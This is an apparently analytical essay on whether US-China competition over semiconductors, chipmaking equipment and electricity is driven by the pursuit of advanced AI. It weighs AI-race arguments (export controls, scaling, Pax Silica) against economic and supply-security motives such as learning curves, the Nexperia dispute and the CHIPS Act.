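# Whether great-power competition over semiconductors and energy is driven by the pursuit of advanced AI

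## What states are competing for, and what "driven by AI" could mean

The United States and China compete for the means of large-scale computing: advanced chips, the machines that make them, and the data centres and electricity needed to run them. Both governments subsidise production at home and restrict what the other can buy. Other states, from Taiwan to the United Arab Emirates, take part as suppliers, hosts or customers. The usual explanation is artificial intelligence (AI). The most capable AI systems run on these goods, and Tom's Hardware reported in *The U.S. and China are engaged in a race over chip development* that both governments see AI as critical to future military and economic power. But phones, cars and weapons also need chips, and electricity has many uses besides computing. How much of the rivalry AI explains depends partly on what the goods are for and partly on what it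 means for a motive to drive a policy.

### From design to data centre

Chips are broadly either logic chips, which calculate, or memory chips, which hold data, as Oxman (2026) told a US House committee. An AI chip combines the two, with stacks of very fast memory packed around a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need.

An AI chip starts as a design, usually an American one. Nvidia is the leading designer, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) lists AMD and Broadcom as the other large ones. The specialised software their engineers use is also mostly American. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025) puts the US share at 51% of world chip design and 68% of design software and licensed circuit designs.

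The design then goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips that other firms design. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, does about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication. TSMC has factories under way in Arizona and Japan, but it is still building most of its new plants in Taiwan. It depends on chipmaking equipment from the United States, Europe and Japan. The hardest machine to replace uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes it.

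Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips on top of one another so that data can reach the processor quickly. Advanced packaging, which TSMC also dominates, then bonds the memory and the processor into a single unit. Assemblers mount the finished chips on boards and slide the boards into racks. A single AI rack holds more than 4,500 packaged chips of all sorts, and chips account for over half the cost of building an AI data centre, according to *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026), a column for the American chipmakers' trade association.

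*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that China has large capacity in older kinds of chip, assembly and electronics manufacturing, and a fast-growing equipment industry, but is constrained in several advanced segments. China also makes some AI chips and refines most of the lesser-known metals that factories in other countries rely on.

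Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economics working paper, compiled the leading suppliers' shares at each stage:

| Stage | Leading share | Where the leaders are |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | 74% in three firms | mostly United States |
| AI chips | 86% in one firm | United States |
| Chipmaking equipment | 70% in five firms | United States, Netherlands, Japan |
| EUV lithography | 100% in one firm | Netherlands |
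| High-bandwidth memory | 100% in three firms | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | 90% in one firm | Taiwan |
| Gallium production | 99% in one country | China |

Suppliers this dominant could raise their prices, but Akimitsu argues that a cutoff is the greater danger. A rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add about 0.1%. But a factory that can get no gallium cannot make the chips that need it. A stage of production is a chokepoint when so few suppliers hold it that whoever controls them can cut others off. The table shows that several countries control chokepoints, which is why no government in this contest feels safe.

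### Why AI takes so many chips and so much power

A language model is a huge collection of numbers called parameters, which start with arbitrary values. During training, computers feed text through the model, measure how badly it predicts the next word, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of words. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large grids of numbers. Many of the multiplications can happen at the same time, so developers speed up training by spreading it over thousands of chips. The finished model uses the same kind of arithmetic to produce each word of an answer, so it needs compute (the processing capacity used to train and run models) for as long as people use it.

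Memory also sets a minimum number of chips needed to run a model. Nvidia's B300 chip carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as its older H200. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so it takes four B300s just to hold the model, before serving any users.

Akimitsu cites an estimate that the compute used in training has doubled roughly every six months since neural networks took off. At that pace, it grows about a thousandfold in five years. Better chips provide some of the added compute, and developers get the rest by buying more chips.

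All those chips turn electricity into heat, and cooling them takes more electricity. The United States and the United Arab Emirates have agreed on a data centre in Abu Dhabi that will eventually draw 5 gigawatts, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *The AI Race Through a Geopolitical Lens*. At full power for a year, it would use about 44 terawatt-hours, or 1% of US electricity generation in 2025. Data centres of all kinds took 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and the projections Akimitsu cites put them between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. The range is wide because nobody knows how much of the planned construction will happen. New supply comes slowly, as a typical American generator now waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid. Power has become enough of a worry that TSMC sends its own staff to check whether American data centres will have it, its chief executive said on an October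 2026 results call transcribed in 张's *台积电法说会*.

Very little of this chain serves AI alone, but AI's share varies widely by stage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes HBM and advanced packaging as almost exclusively AI products. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the HBM and packaging but only about 12% of the advanced logic. Much of the remaining logic went into phones, personal computers and networking gear.

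AI can dominate the chip industry's revenue while most chips go to other uses, because AI chips are expensive. Deloitte estimates that they bring in about half of the industry's revenue on less than 0.2% of the units it sells. This helps explain why TSMC's revenue figures seem to differ from Epoch AI's count of silicon wafers. In the third quarter of 2026, "high-performance computing" brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue, smartphones 21%, and cars and connected devices 4% each. The first category also includes ordinary desktop and laptop processors, as TweakTown pointed out in *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history*. AI's share of advanced factory capacity is likely to rise, since the next generation of AI chips moves to a newer process that phone makers already use.

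### Who competes, and with what

The United States and China are the main competitors. American firms add 37% of the value in the global chip industry, the largest share of any country, according to Yole Group. China is the largest market for chips and the largest maker of electronics. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control stages of chip production that both countries need. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have money, energy and their own AI ambitions.

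Governments in this contest use several tools. An export control requires a government licence before an item goes to a foreign country or user. China imposed one on gallium in 2023, then banned sales of the metal to the United States the following year. Subsidies support domestic industry. The third round of China's national chip fund aims to spend 344 billion yuan, about $48 billion, on weak spots such as lithography and design software. Tariffs tax a rival's goods, and the United States imposed them on Chinese imports worth hundreds of billions of dollars in 2018 and 2019. A government can also shut foreign technology out of its own market. *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race* (Carchidi and Soliman, 2024) cites a 2019 American order that stopped telecoms firms from installing foreign equipment deemed a security risk; a ban on foreign chips works the same way. A country that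 needs power for data centres can build more plants or put the data centres where power is available. INSEAD Knowledge attributes the Abu Dhabi project to America's energy shortage and the slow pace of building at home.

Those examples suggest that a single motive is unlikely to explain every policy. A tariff on hundreds of billions of dollars of general merchandise has no obvious connection to language models, and a fund for lithography may or may not have one.

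### Three different claims

People who say that AI drives the competition may mean any of three things.

People who say AI drives the competition may mean that AI is why it exists, so that without AI Washington and Beijing would have no serious quarrel over chips or power. This is the strongest version, and it would be false if the dispute was well under way before AI mattered to governments. A weaker version holds that there would have been some rivalry anyway, but that AI raised the stakes and is why the competition has grown since 2022. The narrowest version is that particular rules or subsidies would not exist without AI.

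The narrow version can be true of some rules and not others, even if the boldest version is false. People often present evidence for one claim as evidence for another, and chip sales are the most common example. LaRocca reports worldwide sales of $795.6 billion in 2025 and a forecast of $1.5 trillion for 2026, and AI accounts for much of the increase. These figures are good evidence of what companies are buying, but much weaker evidence of why governments are blocking, taxing and subsidising industries, because a market can boom without states competing over it. Showing that AI enlarged the rivalry would require evidence that it changed what governments did.

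### Testing for a motive

The natural way to check whether a motive drove a policy is to ask whether the government would have adopted the policy in the same form and at the same time without that motive.

China was a major buyer of HBM in 2024. Samsung alone shipped an estimated $1.4 billion worth to Chinese customers that December, before a new round of American controls nearly closed the market. American limits on these sales are easy to attribute to AI. If machine learning had stalled years earlier, HBM would be a niche product, and it is hard to see why Washington would have restricted it. The ban on selling EUV machines to China is harder to attribute to AI. Without AI, those machines would still be used to make processors for phones and computers, and a government trying to hold back Chinese industry or the Chinese armed forces would still have a reason to withhold them.

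The EUV case also exposes a flaw in the test. Suppose Washington wanted the ban both for AI and for military advantage, and either reason would have been enough. Removing either one alone would leave the ban in place, so applying the test mechanically would lead to the conclusion that neither caused it. The words "in the same form and at the same time" help a little, since AI might explain why a rule came early or went unusually far even if some version of it was coming anyway, but they don't remove the problem.

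Nobody can rerun history without AI, so the answer has to come from indirect and imperfect evidence. Officials' own explanations are the obvious place to start, but officials may tailor their public reasons to an audience. American law permits export controls chiefly on grounds of national security and foreign policy, so an official with commercial aims has an incentive to talk about security. Sometimes officials don't give a motive at all. In May 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, called the EUV restriction "the single most important export control we have". His role suggests an AI motive, but an official concerned mainly with trade or military power could have said the same thing.

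The timing of a policy is not enough to show whether AI drove it, because governments act on forecasts as well as events. The United States issued its broad chip controls in October 2022, some weeks before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot boom did not trigger them, but officials may have expected more capable AI. Policies adopted after the boom were not necessarily caused by it either, since plenty of other things have happened since 2022.

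The scope of a rule is better evidence of a government's aims than a speech, because drafting a rule forces choices. A rule that restricts HBM but not phone processors, for example, suggests that AI is the target. A broad rule is harder to interpret, since a government worried only about AI might restrict general-purpose factory equipment because a narrower rule would be easy to get around. INSEAD Knowledge interprets American chip limits as aimed at China's computing capacity and also at its car, telecoms, utility, healthcare and military sectors. That may be right, but damage to those sectors could equally be a side effect that the US government was willing to accept.

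Conflicts between aims are probably the most revealing evidence, since a government that has to give something up shows which aim it values more. Economists infer consumers' preferences from their purchases in a similar way, but the inference is weaker for states. A government that relaxes a chip control in return for a trade concession may care little about AI, or may have concluded that those chips made little difference to AI. Officials who favored the control may also have been overruled, or a well-connected company may have persuaded the government to relax it. A single trade shows only how the officials then in office ranked two things on those terms.

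### When AI is itself a means

Few governments want advanced AI for its own sake. They want it because they expect it to make them richer, stronger in war, or harder to coerce. The rival explanations rest on the same motives, so better evidence would not solve the problem of telling them apart from the AI explanation. For example, a finance minister who backs AI for the sake of growth seems to confirm both accounts.

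Some definitions of AI leadership already include broader economic and military competition. Carchidi and Soliman define "AI supremacy" as a state's having the greatest relative ability to manage the whole chain from basic research through commercial products and military uses to geopolitics. That is a sensible goal for a strategist, but the definition cannot help establish motive. It counts almost any economic or military move involving computers as part of the pursuit of AI, which makes the claim that AI drives the competition true by definition.

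A workable test is to count AI as the driver of a measure only if the measure would not make sense without AI. The test ignores what the AI is ultimately for, so if Washington restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because it fears Chinese military AI, AI is the driver. A subsidy for factories that make car chips does not count, even if a minister mentions AI when announcing it, because it serves jobs and supply security whether or not AI exists. In energy, a gas plant that a state approves to power an AI data centre counts, but a transmission line that would pay for itself through demand from electric cars and air conditioning does not.

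Advanced AI here means the most capable general systems of the day and their expected successors, up to systems that outperform people at most work. Governments also want narrower AI, such as software that steers a car or inspects parts on an assembly line. INSEAD Knowledge contrasts an American pursuit of human-level AI with a Chinese preference for practical applications. If that contrast is even roughly right, the two governments could be competing for the same chips to build different kinds of AI, with only the United States pursuing advanced AI.

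The convention is strict, and it is biased against attributing policies to AI. If AI was one of two sufficient reasons for a measure, as it may have been for the restrictions on EUV machines, the measure makes sense without AI and so does not count as driven by it, however much AI mattered to the officials who approved it. A broad restriction that fails the test can be explained without AI, but AI may still have been one of the reasons for it.

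## The case that advanced AI is the main motive

Of the competing explanations, the one that puts advanced AI first has the most fully worked-out argument. It runs in five steps:

1. Training with more compute yields more capable models.
2. More capable models bring decisive economic and military advantages.
3. Of the things a model needs, chips are the one that a state can most easily deny to a rival.
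4. A lead may compound through recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, in its full form without human help.
5. States that see all this therefore compete for chips, and for the electricity to run them.

In a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips. If China got them too, he wrote, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent, money and industry behind military uses. If China did not, the United States and its allies would have the technology to themselves for a while, and could perhaps use it to build still better AI and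 keep the lead. He called well-enforced export controls the only thing that could stop China from getting millions of chips.

### How much compute buys

The first step in this argument has the most evidence. Developers have found that models improve smoothly as training runs get bigger, a pattern they call scaling laws. In Amodei's hypothetical example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. The tenfold increase in cost for each gain explains the demand for chips, but it also means that a rival with a tenth of the budget is only 20 points behind.

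Better methods help a rival catch up. Amodei guessed that they cut the cost of training a model of a given quality about fourfold a year. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that sketches two futures for the rivalry, cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. At Amodei's rate, a country with one-eleventh of its rival's compute would need about 21 months of improvements to train what the rival can already train, which is within the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for.

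Amodei wrote the essay in reply to people who thought chip controls had failed. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just come close to the best American models for a reported training cost of $6 million. Amodei answered that the cost of training a model of any given quality is always falling, and that companies spend the savings on better models instead of buying fewer chips. DeepSeek also reportedly had substantial computing power, with about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth around $1 billion.

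Anthropic's paper goes further and calls the contest for AI leadership "in large part a race for compute". In its view, talent, data and clever methods are irrelevant if a developer has too few chips. Yet it puts American models only "at least several months" ahead, even though it cites an analysis that expected Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce just 4% as much processing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese companies smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models, which means training on their outputs. If that is right, compute matters as much as Anthropic thinks, but a country can compete with much less of its own than one would expect in a race for compute.

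### What capable models are good for

In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei predicts that AI will probably become the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation. He imagines a data centre holding 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, 10 million to drone manufacture, 10 million to weapons research and so on. A country three years behind, he suggests, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

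The best real-world evidence so far that a lead in AI matters comes from computer security. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, a December 2025 statement to a Senate subcommittee, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organisations. The AI did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a stronger model, Mythos Preview, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A lead of a few months is useful in this field because whoever finds a flaw first can either fix it or exploit it. It is a much bigger claim that a lead in AI would give a country a decisive advantage across a whole economy or in a war.

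R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, thinks this argument puts the emphasis in the wrong place. He argued on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that power comes from spreading AI through the economy, and that a brilliant model that stays in the laboratory does little for a country. The AI companies partly agree. Chhabra warned that the United States could build the best models and still lose if its companies and armed forces were slow to use them, and noted that China's manufacturing and defence base is more than twice the size of America's. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster.

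If adoption matters this much, states still need chips, because running models for millions of users takes a lot of compute. But the second step of the argument changes, because a capable model brings a large advantage to a country that also has the factories, customers and armed forces to use it. Governments wanted all three long before AI.

### Why chips are the lever

Chhabra told the senators that leadership in AI depends on energy, talent and compute, and that China meaningfully lags only in compute. He called AI chips and the tools to make them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Washington can restrict China's access to chips and tools, but it has no way to cut China off from electricity or from its own engineering graduates. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added.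 On this account, governments compete over chips by trying to block a rival's supply, but in energy they can only build more capacity of their own.

Chhabra considers chipmaking equipment an even better lever than chips. Buyers can stockpile or smuggle chips, but a full set of chipmaking tools is much harder to replace. Chinese companies do get access to restricted chips. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China, according to Anthropic. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because American rules cover the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei argues that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to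 hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

Using this kind of leverage may also weaken it. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, said on the same podcast that the controls are slowing Chinese laboratories for now but have also pushed China to try to reproduce almost the entire chip industry at home. Chan doubts that China will catch up fully, but even partial success would leave Washington with less to withhold.

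### Whether a lead would last

The fourth step matters because it turns a temporary advantage into a prize worth almost any sacrifice. A simple example shows what this step requires. Suppose two developers follow the same path a year apart, and both improve fourfold a year on some measure, so the leader is four times ahead. Once AI reaches a certain level, it does so much of the research that progress speeds up to sixteenfold a year. The leader reaches that level first, and by the time the follower does, the leader is sixteen times ahead. The gap in ability has quadrupled, but the follower is still only one year behind because it now moves faster too.

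The delay itself can grow only if the leader has something the follower lacks, or uses the year to shut the follower out. Anthropic suggests that compute could be that advantage. More chips allow more experiments, which lead to better methods, and this cycle speeds up as AI systems do more of the research. Distillation can shrink the delay by letting a follower copy part of what the leader learned. In 2025, Amodei cautiously described a durable advantage as "at least the possibility". A government could still act on that possibility if it thought the stakes were high enough.

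### What states should do and what they do

Most people who make this argument are telling governments what to do. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI able to do an AI researcher's job was plausible by 2027, that it could then make many years of progress in one, and that even a small lead might decide a war. He urged American companies to build their largest data centres at home and to guard their research against Chinese spies. He also predicted that the US government would take over the effort by 2027 or 2028, which implies that it had not yet grasped the argument in 2024.

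Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang started from similar premises in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) but came to a different conclusion. They expected that if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would feel threatened enough to sabotage the project by hacking or even bombing the data centres. They therefore advised Washington against a crash programme, but wanted it to keep track of advanced chips and make more of them at home in case of a war over Taiwan. They also claimed that the AI powers already face this threat from one another. They based this claim mainly on how easy sabotage would be, which is an argument about incentives and only weak evidence of what either government has decided.

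So accepting the first four steps does not commit someone to the fifth. Amodei wants export controls partly to avoid a close race. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk in February 2025 that his real worry was an evenly matched contest. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objected that American and Chinese dominance are not the only possible futures.

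The people who believe most firmly in the AI motive also complain that governments don't share it. In the 2026 essay, Amodei recalls how hard it was to persuade most policymakers that anything but a hands-off approach to AI made sense, and regrets that AI is commonly treated as a tool of trade policy. Chhabra said that the Biden administration, which imposed the broadest chip controls to date, had not acted decisively or quickly enough. These complaints are weak evidence, because advocates nearly always want more, but they would be odd if AI were governments' main motive.

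Several proponents of this argument would also profit if governments acted on it. Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and government help exporting American AI. The first two would hold back its Chinese competitors, and the third would help it find customers. Aschenbrenner went on to found an investment fund based on the essay's outlook. Wang ran Scale AI, which sold data and services to AI developers and the US military, and Schmidt, a former head of Google, invests in AI companies. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and Anthropic has turned away business by barring majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate, from using its models. The argument also has supporters outside the AI companies. Alperovitch (2026), in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, told a House committee on behalf of a policy institute that the United States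 is in a race whose stakes "could not be higher".

### From belief to policy

The case is weakest where it infers that states act on this belief because some officials and companies hold it. Agencies, courts, lobbyists and allies can all shape a policy, and each may support it for a different reason. A good case would need evidence that officials held the belief before they acted, had the power to act, and chose a policy that the belief explains better than other motives do.

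On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the United States issued its broad chip controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, dropped the old American aim of staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies. He said the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Someone who believed that leads in AI compound would also want the largest possible lead.

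But Sullivan was referring to a lead in advanced logic and memory chips. He discussed three families of technology, which were computing, biotechnology and clean energy, and he included AI in the computing family alongside microelectronics and quantum information systems. He valued computing for scientific discovery, economic growth and modernising armed forces. The speech is strong evidence that a powerful official wanted to hold China back in chips. It doesn't show how much of the reason was AI, and it doesn't mention systems that outperform people at most work.

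A few weeks later, Gregory Allen, an AI specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded more firmly in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) that the administration "believes the hype" about AI and its importance for national security. He described the new controls as four chokeholds that only make sense together. The United States would stop selling China its best AI chips. It would also keep Chinese firms from designing substitutes with American software, manufacturing them with American equipment, or building their own equipment from American components. Blocking chip sales alone would have handed Nvidia's Chinese customers to Chinese chip designers. The limits covered only a small part of the chip market at first, but officials meant to keep them fixed as technology advanced, so that China would fall further behind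 each year.

Allen's paper gives two other reasons for the controls. One is military. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" makes the best commercial technology available to its armed forces, and narrower rules had not worked. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling high-end processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but the centres kept getting them through shell companies. On Allen's reading, Washington had concluded by 2022 that the only way to keep chips from the Chinese military was to keep them from China as a whole. The other reason is leverage. Allen thought the administration was using up some of its power over the chip industry to preserve that power for later.

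Allen infers what officials believed from the controls themselves. That is a fair way to read a policy, but the inferred belief cannot then serve as separate evidence of what caused the controls. These sources are also not fully independent of one another. Schmidt's philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, paid for Allen's paper, and Sullivan gave the speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded. Chhabra was a senior technology official on Sullivan's staff before joining Anthropic. These links give the AI account some support by showing that people associated with the argument were close to power, but they also mean that the apparent consensus may reflect the views of a single network.

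Like chip sales, companies' spending is poor evidence of what governments want. Chan attributes American spending on data centres, estimated at $1 trillion or more for 2027, to a race among the companies themselves to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, a US-led partnership to secure the supply chain for chips and AI, is the clearest attempt to build a foreign policy around the AI race. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, launched it on 12 December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. Ten more countries joined in June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

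Helberg explained its purpose in a discussion at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, published as *Pax Silica* (2026). He said that to win the AI race, the United States would have to make the best technology, win the largest market share, and secure its supply chains. Shortages of chips or minerals, he argued, would slow everything else. Members would agree on which technologies and infrastructure count as sensitive, act together when a competitor floods the market with cheap goods, and invest jointly in mines, refineries, chip factories and shipping. Private companies would run the projects.

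Little of that list depends on AI. Any country that builds phones, cars or missiles would benefit from mines, ports and rules against dumping. Helberg said that companies had started to care about their suppliers after China restricted exports. He added that this supply-chain work was "not a China strategy" but an American one, about the economy. But a month later, New India Abroad's *U.S. pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* reported that Helberg told lawmakers the subject was survival, not tariffs or trade deficits.

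Pax Silica also does not fit the compute-to-power argument, which implies that a country should hoard chips, or at least share them only among trusted friends. The partnership promised its partners access to the full range of American AI technology, and as of March 2026 it had no licensing requirements attached. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it as an about-face from the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to limit exports of AI chips to most of the world, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

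Within days of the launch, Helberg went further and defended the approval of some Nvidia AI chips for sale to China. He argued that winning the AI race takes "the best innovation and the most diffusion", the Kyiv Post reported in *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. Earlier that month, Chhabra had urged senators to keep such chips from China, also to win the AI race. Both may have been sincere, but if the same goal can justify selling a chip and banning it, we learn very little from an official citing it about why the government chose one or the other.

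### Race talk in the service of other aims

Some observers think talk of an AI race is largely a way to sell policies that governments want anyway. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, said on the podcast that the Trump administration often uses the race to explain its push to produce more energy and limit regulation of AI companies. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, for example, has said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Edelman called the race "a rationalization of policy", added after the fact, and did not think it motivated most of what Washington does. Edelman argued that American politics responds well to a competitor, as it did to the Soviet Union.

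Edelman conceded that some people in both countries truly see a race, and that the idea is more "baked into the dynamic" in China than in the United States, where politicians use it more as a tool. Chan thinks Chinese leaders care more about applying AI than about reaching AGI first, a view similar to one published in INSEAD Knowledge.

These are the opinions of well-informed people in conversation, and Edelman left government years before the decisions in question. A minister who wants more power plants for the sake of jobs may also believe that AI needs them, so using the argument doesn't show that he doubts it. Stronger evidence of conviction would be a government giving up something else it wanted in order to pursue AI. Talk of a race is almost no evidence when it accompanies a policy that the government would have liked anyway, and the newest part of Pax Silica seems to be such a policy.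 Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that 35 countries signed Pax Silica's "Declaration on AI Opportunity" in June 2026. According to MLex, the declaration commits them to favour growth over strict regulation of AI, which American AI companies are unlikely to oppose.

Chip controls are harder to dismiss as salesmanship. They reduce American companies' sales in one of their largest markets and strain relations with allies whose companies also lose business, so a government needs a serious reason to impose them. Fear of Chinese AI would be serious enough, but so would fear of the Chinese military or a wish to keep control of the chip industry. In 2022, Sullivan and Allen mentioned all three.

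## The case that the motives are mainly economic

Governments competed over industries long before language models existed, usually over ones that, like chipmaking, paid well, sold abroad and supplied many other industries. On this account, the United States, China, Japan and the European Union want chip factories for much the same reasons they once wanted steelworks and car plants, and AI is just the newest large source of demand for chips.

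The industry was making this argument well before the AI boom. Parpala (2014), in *The U.S. Semiconductor Industry*, a paper for the American chipmakers' trade association, credited chips with 30.3% of all the US growth that came from innovation between 1960 and 2007. A lobby group's estimate deserves some suspicion, but the wages are easier to check. In March 2022 the industry's average pay was about $207,000 a year in Oregon and $371,000 in California, according to Sargent, Sutter and Singh (2023), in *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for Congress by its research service. Wages like these give senators from either state a reason to want another chip factory, whatever they think about AI.

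### Why an early lead pays

Chips get cheaper to make with experience, because a new process spoils many chips at first and engineers find and remove the causes as they make more. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of memory chips made between 1974 and 1992 and found that the cost of a chip fell by an average of 20% each time cumulative output doubled. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimated a fall of about 22% for foundries, using data from 2004 to 2019.

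If the first unit costs c₁, the cost per unit after H units is roughly c₁ × H^γ. At a learning rate of 20%, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the unit cost by 20%, and γ is about −0.32. A company that has made eight times as many chips as its rival is three doublings ahead, so its cost per chip is about half the rival's (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The newcomer has to sell at a loss until it catches up, which few private investors will fund but a government might.

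Factories also cost so much that small producers struggle. A $10 billion plant adds $1,000 to the cost of each wafer if it makes 10 million wafers in its lifetime, and $2,000 if it makes half as many. Higher sales also pay for more research. If two companies each spend 20% of their revenue on research and one sells four times as much, that company has four times the research budget. It will probably be the first to reach the next generation of chips and start learning to make them.

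A subsidy can speed up the cycle by letting a factory cut its prices, sell more, gain experience and lower its costs again the following year. Foreign factories lose orders and the experience that comes with them, which gives their governments a reason to subsidise too. *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policies in the Global Economy* (2024) models such a subsidy race across many industries, and most major economies, including China, end up considerably better off. But when China's subsidies in the model varied at random, from a tenth to almost twice the ideal level, China often gained little or lost.

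Economists see reasons for governments to subsidize chips, but are less sure that the subsidies are wise. Irwin and Klenow found that companies learn three times as much from their own output as from another company's, but that learning spreads between countries as easily as within them, so some of the benefit of a national subsidy goes to foreigners. Goldberg and colleagues add that a company that keeps the full benefit of its own learning has enough reason to invest without a subsidy. A government may still want factories at home, because learning tends to concentrate production in a few companies and places, where an accident or war could cut off everyone's supply.

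### Shortages of cheap chips

That danger became real in 2021. Early in the pandemic, carmakers expected poor sales and cancelled chip orders. Electronics companies took the freed factory capacity, so little was left when carmakers tried to order again. The median stock of chips held by companies that use them fell from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five in 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need for Congress to Pass U.S. Innovation*. The worst bottlenecks included older logic chips for cars and medical devices.

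AlixPartners' *Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion* (September 2021) forecast that carmakers would make 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year. That is about $27,000 in lost revenue per vehicle, often because carmakers lacked parts that cost a few dollars.

A quarrel between governments caused another car-chip shortage in 2025. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes very simple chips, such as single transistors. On 30 September the Dutch economy minister invoked an emergency law over what the ministry called serious failures in how Nexperia was run. The aim was to keep Nexperia's products available in an emergency, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

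China then banned exports of Nexperia's chips. The company makes many of them in Europe but finishes them in China, and about 70% of its shipments had come from one plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Caixin Global's *China Netherlands Tussle Over Nexperia Threatens Global Auto Supply Chain* (2025) reported that Honda halved production at a Canadian plant and then planned to stop it for a week. Yet S&P Global (2025) puts Nexperia's share of the market for the simple car chips it makes at only about 5% by revenue, though much higher by number of chips.

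On 1 November, Beijing said it would exempt some of the chips from its export ban (Crellin, *China to exempt Nexperia chips from semiconductor export ban*, 2025). The Dutch government suspended its order later that month after what it called constructive meetings with Chinese officials (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The company is still divided. In November 2026, Nexperia sought $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others, accusing them of building a rival supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejects the allegations (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026).

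Nexperia's transistors cannot be used to train language models, so the dispute shows that governments will fight over chips that have almost nothing to do with AI. It is less clear that they were fighting over wealth, because the Dutch wanted a secure supply and China used its control over the last stage of production to pressure them.

### What Congress paid for

The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, provides $52.7 billion for the American chip industry. Of this, $39 billion helps companies build and equip factories, and $11 billion pays for research. The Defense Department gets $2 billion, and the remaining $700 million goes to cooperation with other countries and to training workers. Companies can also claim a tax credit worth 25% of what they invest in chip factories and chipmaking equipment.

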